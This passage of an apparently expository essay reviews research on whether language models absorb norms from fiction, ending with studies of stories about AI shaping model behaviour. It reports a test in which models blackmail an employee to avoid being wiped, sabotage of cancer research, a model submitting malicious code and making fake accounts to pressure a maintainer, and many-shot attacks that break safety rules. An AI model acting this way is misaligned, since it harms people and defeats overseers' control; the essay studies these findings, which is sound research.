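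A later project at Georgia Tech and the University of Kentucky used published stories in which behaviour was already marked as good or bad. *Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character a sentence describes determines its label. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the names with pronouns and trained several models on half of the sentences. They tested the models on the other half and then, without further training, on fictional events from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and from plot summaries of science fiction series and films.

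| Correct answers (%) | Comic strip | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 51 | 74 | 63 |
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8 | 74.1 | 65.0 |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.1 |
| BERT, with extra training on the new stories | – | 83.8 | 87.4 |

BERT scored only 61.4 percent on the comic before training and did very well after it. Frazier and colleagues describe its accuracy on other stories as high, but the transfer looks weaker next to the first row of the table, which is calculated from their other figures. On *Plotto*, BERT did no better than a program that gives every event the same label. It did learn something, since it recognised about half of the less common kind of event, which such a program would always miss. XLNet, a rival model from 2019, transferred better to science fiction and worse to *Plotto*. Training on a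 comic about sharing toys helped the models a little with stories about forgery and space battles, but a few hundred labelled examples from the new stories helped far more.

The crowd workers who labelled the new stories had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. Their labels are therefore closer to a descriptive norm than an injunctive one, since a pirate who steals is behaving badly but isn't surprising anyone. Twenty people answered the same question about the comic and matched its labels only 81.8 percent of the time. Because the question involved surprise, BERT's higher score doesn't mean that it understood manners better than they did.

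Models can also pick up injunctive norms without labels. BERT represents a question such as "Should I lie?" as a list of numbers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found a direction in these numbers that runs roughly from things one shouldn't do to things one should. An act's position along it correlated well with people's ratings. BERT wasn't trained to make moral judgements. It was trained on novels and Wikipedia, and encyclopedias rarely contain advice against acts such as lying, so the novels are a plausible source. Comparing Roland and So's two versions of BERT, one trained with novels and one without, would have been an ideal way to check this, but nobody seems to have done it.

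Researchers have since moved to harder tasks. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) collected Chinese and English stories with morals and found that the models of the time struggled to connect the stories to their morals. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), models are given a story with a good action and a bad one and must state the rule that separates them.

Bad examples may also influence models less than good ones. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave eight models accounts of past good or bad deeds before a moral choice. In seven of them, good deeds raised the chance of a moral choice by more than bad deeds lowered it, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. One model, Ministral, became more likely to choose well after reading about bad deeds. In four models, the effect was weaker when another named character had done the deeds, as in most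 fiction. The accounts were in the prompt, not the training data, but if training works similarly, counting transgressions overstates their influence.

### Whose norms these are

The lesson of a story depends partly on the reader. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the hardworking ant refuses to share its food. Wu and Piper point out in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) that one reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded and another that those who have plenty should share.

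To see whether models reflect such differences, the researchers translated Wikipedia summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people per language gave a moral for each novel, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer among the strongest models, did the same while playing a native speaker from the relevant country. The models' morals were more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to each other. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those from their own culture.

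But the models gave much the same answer in every language. GPT-4o's moral for one novel included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and mentioned power, achievement and pleasure less often than people did, at least according to the two models that classified the morals.

The models mainly lacked the range of opinion found among individual readers, since people's answers differed little by culture. On a scale where identical morals score 1, the morals two people gave for the same novel averaged 0.42 if they used different languages and about 0.43 if they used the same one. Wu and Piper can't say whether the models' narrower range comes from the training text or from post-training, and they warn against general claims about cultures because the study used one novel per country.

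The books themselves present some norms more favourably than others. Riedl told Popular Science that AI has to adopt "the values of a particular society", but a library contains books from many societies and periods. Most of Harvard's public-domain books are over a century old, while the novels in BookCorpus were recent. Frazier and colleagues used only *Goofus and Gallant* strips from 1995 to 2017, because ideas of proper behaviour had changed so much since the strip began. They also cut *Plotto*, a book of plot ideas for writers, from 1,462 plot points to 900 to remove overtly racist and misogynistic ones.

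Few narrators say that women should obey men, but a reader can pick up this norm from who gives the orders and who does the cooking. Michalopoulos and Xue found that societies whose tales show men as dominant and women as submissive tend to give women a lower position, both historically and today. Novels taught BERT most about scenes between men and women in a crisis, often with one exerting power over the other, so it could easily pick up old assumptions about the sexes along with the social understanding. With gender roles, a story can distort an injunctive norm as well as a descriptive one.

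Schramowski and colleagues also note that BERT's moral ratings may mainly mirror English-speaking cultures, because it trained on English books and English Wikipedia. Genre may matter even more than language. *Why We Fight Over Fiction*, an Overcoming Bias blog essay, argues that writers prefer situations their readers already know how to judge, such as love affairs, family quarrels and wars, and mostly avoid large firms, agencies and markets unless the wrong is obvious, as when a factory's pollution causes cancer. The essay gives examples rather than counts, but if it is right, fiction offers a lot of guidance on when to forgive a brother and little on when an employee may share a client's data. Companies that use AI agents for office work mostly need the second kind of guidance.

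### Misleading about conduct, useful about judgement

Fiction can therefore misrepresent what people do and still be a good guide to what they approve of. Murder, the clearest example, is far more common in novels than in life, but nearly every character treats it as terrible. Fiction is a less reliable guide to attitudes about jealousy, revenge or persistence in courtship, because narrators disagree about them and some reward what most people would condemn.

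The evidence supports this conclusion better for texts than for models. Counts show that fiction exaggerates violence, and evidence from folklore and human readers shows that many traditional stories carry judgements. The evidence on modern novels comes mostly from language models reading summaries. Work with BERT shows that a model can absorb some injunctive norms just by predicting text, and work with the comic strip shows that a model can learn them from labelled stories. But nobody appears to have trained models with and without unlabelled novels and then asked them separately about behaviour and judgement, for example how many people in a hundred would keep a found wallet and how wrong it is to keep one. If the conclusion holds for models, those trained with novels should give a higher number than the others but rate keeping the wallet as at least as wrong.

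The distinction between showing an act and approving of it might not hold, because norms about what is common and norms about what is right affect each other. Schramowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people base their moral norms largely on what they think is common. A driver who thinks everyone speeds finds speeding easier to excuse. If models make the same inference, a collection of stories in which characters constantly lie could make lying seem more acceptable to them, even if things end badly for most of the liars.

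## Whether lessons from a story stay inside the story

A reader who learns to expect lies in spy novels is right about the genre, but expecting the same from real people would be a problem. The fictional frame, the cues that mark a text as a story, should stop readers from applying such lessons to real life. In people it does so imperfectly, and better for some lessons than for others.

*Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) argues that people treat information as fictional when they decouple it from the real world. They don't check it against the facts or care whether the people in it exist. But most novels are only partly fictional. Anna may be invented, but the street where she finds the wallet, the bus she catches and the temptation she feels all resemble real ones. Readers therefore can't decouple a whole book and have to sort its contents piece by piece.

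Telling fact from fiction gets harder with time. During a novel or a play, the cover or the theatre shows that it is fiction. A month later, the same person may remember only that a certain poison has no taste, and has to work out where that idea came from. Gander and colleagues propose that people reason from the content (unicorns don't exist, so it must have been a story), recall the source, or rely on a stored link between the memory and the idea of fiction. Any of these can fail. A trained model is in much the same position as that person, because its parameters keep no separate record of what it learned from each document.

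### Wrong facts from stories

In 1997, Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students read stories whose characters made false or unsupported claims, for example that mental illness is contagious or that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The students agreed with such claims more than they otherwise would have. This happened only when the story took place at another university, which suggested that people check a story more carefully when they know its setting. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications. Readers again accepted the characters' claims, but the setting made no difference.

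Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested knowledge rather than opinion. People read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then took a general knowledge test. Reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and rereading the story strengthened the effect. Readers knew they were using the stories, but they also tended to believe they had known the answers beforehand, including wrong answers that people rarely give unless they have read the story. This suggests that people can believe a claim even when they know they read it in fiction.

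The effect can be large. In a later experiment with 72 undergraduates, the stories contained factual errors, such as calling the Atlantic the largest ocean. Students gave the story's wrong answer to 37 percent of the questions about those facts, compared with 5 percent when the story had raised the subject without naming an answer. Making the narrator unreliable reduced the effect only slightly. Students repeated 32 percent of the errors when the narrator admitted to being forgetful and irresponsible, compared with 41 percent when the narrator seemed dependable.

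*Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that people picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence. Warnings don't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who knew that the stories contained errors relied on the stories as much as students who didn't. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference. Readers picked up fewer errors, but still some, when they had to flag each one as they came across it.

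A story's content seems to matter more than its label. David Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that readers relied less on wrong facts from stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy and science fiction. By contrast, Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung found in 1999 that a story was just as persuasive when labeled "fiction" as when labeled "news". Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told 1,742 online readers that a short story was based on either true or fictional events. The label made no difference to how they read, although that doesn't show what they believed afterwards.

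A story's false claims may influence readers more as time passes. For *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives* (2007), Appel and Richter gave 58 people a 19-page story about a kidnapping, which contained eight true claims and eight false ones. Another 23 people read a story that mentioned none of these subjects. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about the claims straight away, and the other half about two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. The true claims had no significant effect at either time. Appel and Richter suggest that readers forget that a claim came from a story sooner than they forget the claim itself.

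The growth is uncertain because different people took the immediate and delayed tests, with only 29 in each group. Based on the published standard errors, a difference of 0.27 points or more would arise by chance about one time in seven. The statistically significant result was the widening gap between true and false claims.

These experiments show that people can come to believe false information they read in a story, but they probably exaggerate how much misinformation people get from ordinary novels. Researchers planted the errors, whereas a novelist has little reason to get facts about the oceans wrong. Wimmer and colleagues cite a study in which frequent readers of fiction and frequent readers of nonfiction had equally good general knowledge. If readers picked up many false facts from novels, the fiction readers should have done worse, unless they made up for it with other reading.

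### What soap operas changed

The best evidence about norms comes from radio and television. Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two communities that come into conflict over land. The authorities would have censored any mention of Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was clear. Some characters explain the causes of violence to each other, and others show what people can do about it, including a young couple from opposite sides who start a peace movement.

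Paluck randomly assigned 12 communities to this drama or to one about health (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, 2009). Forty adults in each community, 480 in all, gathered once a month for a year to hear the latest four episodes.

The drama barely changed listeners' personal beliefs. They were no more likely than the health groups to think that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it, or that marriage between groups brings peace. In discussions, they were more likely to blame violence on evil people (17 percent versus 5 percent), although the drama taught that average people become violent through ordinary psychological processes. They may have taken that view from the plot, in which power-hungry leaders stir up hatred, rather than from the lectures.

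The drama had a larger effect on norms. Listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that they should talk about painful experiences, and that trusting others isn't naive. The drama also had a clear effect on the advice parents give about marriage. After a year of listening, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 percent chance.

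Paluck groups these answers as perceptions of social norms, both descriptive and injunctive, but the answers that changed were mostly about what people should do. Both sets of listeners agreed about equally with the one statement that plainly described other people, "There is mistrust in my community". A year of stories about neighbours attacking each other and reconciling didn't make Rwandans think their own neighbours any more or less trusting.

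The drama also affected behaviour. At the end of the year, each community received a stereo to share. The health groups quickly agreed to leave it with the local authority. The drama groups questioned that suggestion and proposed sharing responsibility or electing someone to look after it. The trial covered only 12 communities and used a drama designed to teach, so it can't show what ordinary fiction does. But it is rare evidence that a story can change behaviour as well as answers to a questionnaire.

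Brazilian soap operas spread a norm of small families by accident. Their writers kept families small to keep the cast manageable, and 62 percent of the main female characters had no children. The Globo network, which broadcast the programmes, reached some areas years before others, for reasons more to do with political favours than family life, so Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues could compare areas with and without its signal. Women within reach of the signal were 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, about the effect of two more years of schooling. Divorce also rose slightly where the signal arrived. About a fifth of the heroines between 1975 and 1984 were divorced, when only about 3 in 100 Brazilian marriages ended in divorce.

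This is the closest human parallel to the worry about language models. Viewers seem to have picked up a norm from how often they saw it on screen, although no character recommended it. But they may instead have copied the childless heroines because these characters were often rich and glamorous. The news and advertisements carried on the same signal may also have influenced them.

Fiction doesn't always have such effects. Most studies find that people who watch crime series and people who don't have similar views of forensic evidence, though lawyers have long worried that these series lead jurors to expect it in every case.

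One reason for the difference may be how much relevant experience people have. *Imagine this* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people who imagine themselves in a new situation draw on remembered films and novels when they have no experience of their own. Rwandans knew from daily life how much their neighbours trusted each other, so they had little to learn about it from a radio drama. If this explanation is right, language models may be more prone than people to carry over lessons from stories, because they can compare the stories only with other texts, not with daily life.

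### Cruelty that readers won't accept

Readers accept ghosts and time travel in fiction, but many balk when a narrator says that a cruel act was right. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. In a well-known example from Kendall Walton, a narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Most readers conclude that something is wrong with the narrator, rather than that killing girls is right in the world of the story.

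This resistance depends partly on how the story is framed. Shen-yi Liao and colleagues found in 2014 that readers were less resistant to a story in which a terrible act was right if it read like an ancient myth than if it read like a police drama. Making a story seem more remote therefore seems to make readers more willing to accept its morals within the story, but less likely to carry its facts over to the real world.

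Resistance suggests that fiction can change people's views of how common cruelty is more easily than their views of whether it is wrong. The Rwandan drama did change views about what people should do, but towards trust and openness, which few listeners would have found repugnant.

If a narrator has praised cruelty for ten pages, the best prediction is usually more praise, and a model in pretraining would be penalized more for predicting that the narrator will suddenly condemn it. Training on the story therefore wouldn't teach the model to object to cruelty, though other texts or post-training could.

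Even people can only resist claims that they notice. The philosophers Goffin and Friend warn that fiction may strengthen prejudice, and their warning deserves attention partly for this reason. In several experiments, reading suitable stories reduced people's prejudice, for instance against Arab Muslims. According to Wimmer and colleagues, Goffin and Friend accept that stories can do this, but point out that the experiments don't show that other stories do no harm.

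This is a good objection because a library contains many stories that no researcher would choose for such an experiment. Those stories can pass on a prejudice that no narrator states, as happens with gender roles.

### What other texts leave out

Even if novels had no influence on a model's picture of real life, the model would have to get that picture from other texts, which overrepresent unusual events because people seldom write down what everyone already knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme drew attention to this problem, called reporting bias, in 2013, when many researchers hoped that computers could learn common sense by counting statements in large collections of text. The collection Gordon and Van Durme examined mentioned people murdering more often than people breathing.

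In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested whether neural language models had overcome this bias. The models did somewhat better than simple counting on common things that people rarely mention, but they also overestimated very rare events, which made the bias worse. A year later, Cory Paik and colleagues studied the colours of 521 everyday objects. Writers mention black sheep more readily than white ones, for example, because readers already expect sheep to be white. The models' answers were closer to the colours mentioned in text than to the colours people said the objects had. Models that had also trained on pictures did better.

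All of these models are long out of date. A current chatbot can correctly answer that most sheep are white and that people breathe far more often than they kill. It is harder for a model to learn how people usually treat each other, because few texts state, for example, how often business partners keep their promises. The model has to infer this, largely from cases that someone thought worth writing about.

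### How story cues change a prediction

Whether a passage appears to be fiction can matter far more to a model's predictions than the amount of fiction in its training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that betrayal follows a promise in 30 percent of fictional passages and 2 percent of others. To predict what follows a promise in a new passage, a model that has learned both rates needs to weight them by how likely the passage is to be fiction.

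If the wording suggests a 10 percent chance of fiction, the predicted chance of betrayal is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.018 = 0.048, or 4.8 percent.

Now suppose that the promise comes at midnight, in a ruined chapel, from a man with a scar. These cues might raise the chance of fiction to 90 percent, and the prediction becomes

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.270 + 0.002 = 0.272, or 27.2 percent.

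What would happen if the developer had removed half of the fiction from the training data? Of every 100 passages with such cues, 90 used to be fiction and 10 were not. Halving the fiction leaves 45 and 10, so the chance that a passage with these cues is fiction falls only to 45/55, or about 82 percent. The prediction is then

0.818 × 0.30 + 0.182 × 0.02 ≈ 0.245 + 0.004 = 0.249, or 24.9 percent.

| Training data | Few story cues | Strong story cues |
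|---|---|---|
| All the fiction | 4.8% | 27.2% |
| Half the fiction | 3.5% | 24.9% |

Removing half of the fiction lowers the prediction in the chapel by 2.3 percentage points, whereas the prediction differs by 22.4 points between few story cues and strong ones. To lower the chapel prediction to 4.8 percent by removal alone, the developer would have to remove almost 99 percent of the fiction. Where there are few story cues, halving the fiction makes a larger relative difference, but the risk is already small.

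The model in this example makes no mistake, because its predictions match the text and it doesn't apply the habits of fictional people to situations it can identify as real. Leakage would mean that it mixed the two rates. At the extreme, a model that didn't distinguish fiction from other text would use a single average for every promise, even one in a bank's letter to a customer.

How bad that would be depends on what share of the promises in the training data come from fiction. If fiction supplied 2 percent of them, the average would be 2.6 percent, close to the rate outside fiction. If it supplied half, because characters in novels make promises much more often than the writers of manuals do, the average would be 16 percent. A small share of fiction in the whole collection is therefore only partly reassuring, because the effect depends on fiction's share of the passages about the behaviour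 in question, which nobody seems to have measured.

Researchers could test directly whether lessons from fiction carry over to other text by training one model with novels and one without, then comparing their predictions on plainly factual texts, such as a letter from a bank. If lessons stay inside the story, the two models should assign about the same probability to betrayal in those texts and differ mainly on text that resembles a story.

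Predicting an act also differs from choosing it, though less for a language model than for a person, because the model writes by drawing words from its own predictions. If it predicts a 27 percent chance that the man in the chapel will commit a betrayal, he will do so in about 27 percent of its attempts at the next scene.

When an assistant promises a customer a refund, its behaviour depends on which character the model is predicting. Post-training makes the model predict a dependable assistant, even if characters in general often break their word. The pretraining prior would matter most in a situation so much like a story that heroes and villains were a better guide to the next line than helpful assistants. The same model could then be honest in an ordinary office task but dishonest in one with a ruthless boss and a looming deadline.

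### Dark stories in the prompt

Researchers can test some of this without training a new model by putting stories in the prompt. The most extensive test so far is *Bad company corrupts good morals*, for which Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 negative narratives. One hundred were accounts of killings, told by the killer and adapted from real criminal cases. The other 200 were everyday stories about deception, violence, invasions of privacy and the mistreatment of vulnerable people.

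Ten models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, took a standard multiple-choice test of moral judgement with and without such stories before the questions. Each question describes two short scenes and asks whether the first, the second, both or neither contains a clear moral wrong, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

Yu and colleagues report average drops in accuracy of 12 to 31 percent. After the accounts of killings, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60 to 49 percent correct and Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 53 to 39 percent. Nemotron-49B hardly changed, and a few models improved slightly in some settings. The extra errors were concentrated in ambiguous cases and in questions about vulnerable people. Stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people reduced accuracy on questions about such people more than the accounts of killings did.

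Stories in the first person also had stronger effects than the same stories in the third person, by up to 18 percent. This fits *Echoes of Deeds*, in which other characters' deeds influenced some models less. But there may be a simpler explanation: the test scenes are also in the first person, so a model might confuse their narrator with the killer who was speaking just before.

Yu and colleagues compared the negative stories with no story at all, so the drops in score may not come from the stories' negative content. Several pages of unrelated text might lower a model's score even if the text were pleasant. A fair test of whether dark stories corrupt judgement would also need cheerful or neutral stories of the same length. The finding that a story's subject affects which questions the model does worse on is better evidence, because both conditions in that comparison included a story.

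A lower score also doesn't mean that a model has adopted the stories' values. Yu and colleagues found that the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, but Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and a Claude 3 model instead condemned harmless behaviour. If the models had simply learned the stories' norms, all of them should have become more tolerant. Yu and colleagues also report these patterns carelessly in places. They include two Qwen models that aren't in their list of ten, and rank models by "alignment" using the models' original scores on the same test.

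The researchers then asked the model for advice. It normally suggested that a bullied student talk to someone trustworthy, but after stories of bullied students whom nobody helped, its reply included the line "Most people only watch from a distance." When asked about scholarships, it normally gave advice about grades, but after stories of favouritism it recommended learning about hidden networks. Unlike the multiple-choice test, these examples concern descriptive norms, since the model's picture of how people usually behave seems to have become darker.

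Yu and colleagues present selected replies rather than counts, so it isn't clear how often this happened. It may not always be a mistake. If a student describes many incidents in which teachers at the school did nothing, a sensible adviser would expect less of those teachers. But the model would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from stories about invented people or other schools. Yu and colleagues didn't compare stories labelled as fiction with the same stories labelled as fact, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

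Several of the ten models were already old when the study appeared, and stories may affect newer ones less. The effect of stories in a prompt also ends with the conversation, whereas training changes a model permanently. Still, a model whose judgments about people change after a few stories has evidently learned to use stories as evidence about people, and it could only have learned that in training.

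### Whether models act out stories

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about leakage. They argue that models absorb the conventions of human storytelling, such as heroes, villains, underdogs and the build-up and release of tension, and that these conventions increasingly influence a model's answers as a conversation gets longer. If they are right, a model asked to help with a dispute at work might present it as a struggle between good and evil.

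This is an argument based on other people's experiments. Rigby and colleagues review published studies and propose tools for detecting such patterns, but don't report any measurements of their own. The studies they cite did measure real effects:

- Anil and colleagues (2024) found that models became more likely to break their safety rules as a prompt included more examples of a model doing so.
- Betley and colleagues (2025) found that further training on code with security flaws made models behave badly on unrelated questions.
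- He and colleagues (2024) raised the success rate of attacks on a model from below 20 percent to above 70 percent by training it on as few as 100 carefully chosen harmless examples.
- Yi and colleagues (2026) found that models play virtuous characters well but play villains badly, replacing subtle deceit with crude aggression.

None of these experiments compared stories with other kinds of text. The first three show that examples can change a model's behaviour well beyond what they directly teach, which makes it more plausible that lessons from fiction spread beyond the story. But the abstract of *The Storyteller in the Model* overstates the evidence by describing it as coming from training on a "narrow narrative task", when the task was writing insecure code.

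The finding that models play villains poorly is hard to reconcile with the argument. Fiction is full of convincing villains, so a model that had absorbed storytelling conventions ought to play them well. Yi and colleagues attribute the poor performance to safety training. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training also reflects human text, in which kind characters predominate. If that reply is accepted, both good and bad behaviour would count as inherited from stories, and it is hard to imagine what result could be evidence against the theory.

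Rigby and colleagues raise a stronger objection themselves. Post-training changes a model so much that it is hard to trace any of a finished assistant's habits to the stories in its pretraining data. An assistant might flatter users because it learned to from romances, or because human raters preferred flattering answers. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to give two models the same post-training, only one of which had fiction in its pretraining data.

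A model could also misbehave because it mistakes a real situation for a story. Anthropic has suggested this explanation for the behaviour of one of its models in a test, which the model apparently treated as a dramatic story. The promise example shows how this could happen, since strong enough cues would make betrayal a likely next event even in an office. If this were the only reason for bad behaviour, telling the model that the people involved were real should greatly reduce it.

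In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

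## Stories about AI as a test case

Researchers have studied how fictional AIs affect models more closely than they have studied the effect of any other kind of character. A chatbot conversation usually begins with an instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant", so the model has to predict what an AI assistant would write next. Its training text includes many descriptions of AIs, from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to the systems in news reports and research papers. The model may apply what it learns about AIs to itself, whereas what it learns from novels about jealous husbands, for example, concerns other people.

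This can happen even if the model doesn't mistake fiction for fact. Until a few years ago no AI could scheme against its owners, so almost everything written about scheming AIs was fiction or speculation. A model predicting how an AI would behave under threat may have had little other material to draw on.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users wouldn't want. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2025 that training on text about misaligned AIs could help make a model misaligned, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

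### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers write a short description of a world, such as one in which AIs accept being shut down. A language model turns it into thousands of documents that might exist in that world, including blog posts, lectures and stories. The researchers then train another model to predict this text, as in pretraining, and test whether its behaviour has changed. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a guide to the method, recommends first generating about five documents and reading them for mistakes. It also cites a 2025 finding by Stewart Slocum and colleagues that beliefs implanted this way often behave much like a model's other knowledge.

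Training documents needn't contain examples for a model to copy. For an early experiment, Anthropic created one set of documents describing a Claude that never cheats to get a higher reward in training and another describing a Claude that often does. Both sets discussed cheating without demonstrating it, so any change in behaviour would have to come from what the model had learned about Claude.

The best-known test of the results involves blackmail. In one version, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Researchers count how often the model threatens to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Anthropic published the test in 2025 and found that models from several companies resorted to blackmail.

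### Removing and adding text about AI

Cameron Tice and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on pretraining, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

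The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one good option and one bad one. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the researchers created no documents for those questions.

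| Bad choices (%) | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Documents on misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Documents on well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The columns for post-trained models show results when the models were given the instruction "You are an AI assistant." When the instruction also included a request for honesty and harmlessness, bad choices on the article questions fell to 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text and 9 percent for the one whose training text included well-behaved AIs.

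Adding good examples clearly worked better than removing text about AI. On the article questions, this is partly because the model had trained on an average of about 2,800 documents per question, all showing an AI making the right choice. The textbook results are more impressive because the model had no such documents for those questions. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, so the textbook questions don't show how the trained model would behave in a real job.

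The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so a model that chose it 51 percent of the time may have had no preference rather than having learned to misbehave. On the textbook questions, the added documents made no difference before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct.

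However, when the researchers added the documents about misbehaving AIs only during midtraining, bad choices on the article questions rose to 67 percent, well above chance. That model still made more bad choices than the model with ordinary text (47 versus 41 percent) after both had gone through post-training. Examples of bad behaviour can therefore do lasting harm, at least when a model trains on them late, but models train on novels much earlier, during pretraining.

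Each result comes from a single training run, which cost about $35,000. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, the step that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as mathematics and code. The good examples didn't protect the model against later training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, after which all four models began to misbehave on unrelated questions.

### How much of this was fiction

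The filter removed far more than science fiction, so the improvement could have come from removing safety research, news or novels, or some combination of them. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text using a list of 685 terms, only 32 of which were names of fictional AIs. The filter removed documents for containing phrases such as "large language models" or the names of AI companies. Among the documents it flagged were a news report on military ethics that mentioned a mine-detecting robot and a podcast transcript about how humans might treat a rival species.

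The synthetic documents also mixed science fiction passages and film plots with research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The researchers didn't test each type separately.

The researchers also tested two collections made up only of stories, but neither worked nearly as well. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain works of fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The rewritten works averaged about 169,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The other collection had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. When the researchers told the model trained on these stories that it was this being, it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But the researchers had also filtered text about AI out of the story models' training data, which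 reduces bad choices even without stories.

Tice and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The main synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. They were also entirely about an AI's decision, whereas most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters. And a model this small may not be able to apply what it learned from an AI's kindness on a raft to a question about deceiving its developers. All three explanations suggest that ordinary novels would influence a model less per word than documents written to teach it something. They don't show that novels would have no effect, especially on larger models.

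### Kinder stories and less blackmail

Anthropic's researchers got much better results with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They thought post-training had more likely left a gap than accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Most of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without the email tools and independent work of the blackmail test. On this view, the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story.

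Part of the evidence comes from a related test in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the character Claude more than AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only some of the misbehavior.

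The researchers then tried to change the prior. They had a model write clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat examples. It misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than a model trained only on the chat examples, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

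A later set of about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, was meant to show an AI's decisions and the reasons for them. Narrators described the AI's inner life as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to other synthetic documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large collection combining stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

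The same group found that reasons mattered in chat examples too. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Novels also give many reasons for what people do, though many of those reasons are bad.

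Training on conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training on stories. It took 3 million tokens to reduce the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests to about 1 percent.

The benefits also lasted through reinforcement learning. But the models in that experiment had trained on documents about the constitution, and the researchers don't report the same test for stories alone. For reinforcement learning, they had also chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which would tend to reinforce what the models had learned from the documents.

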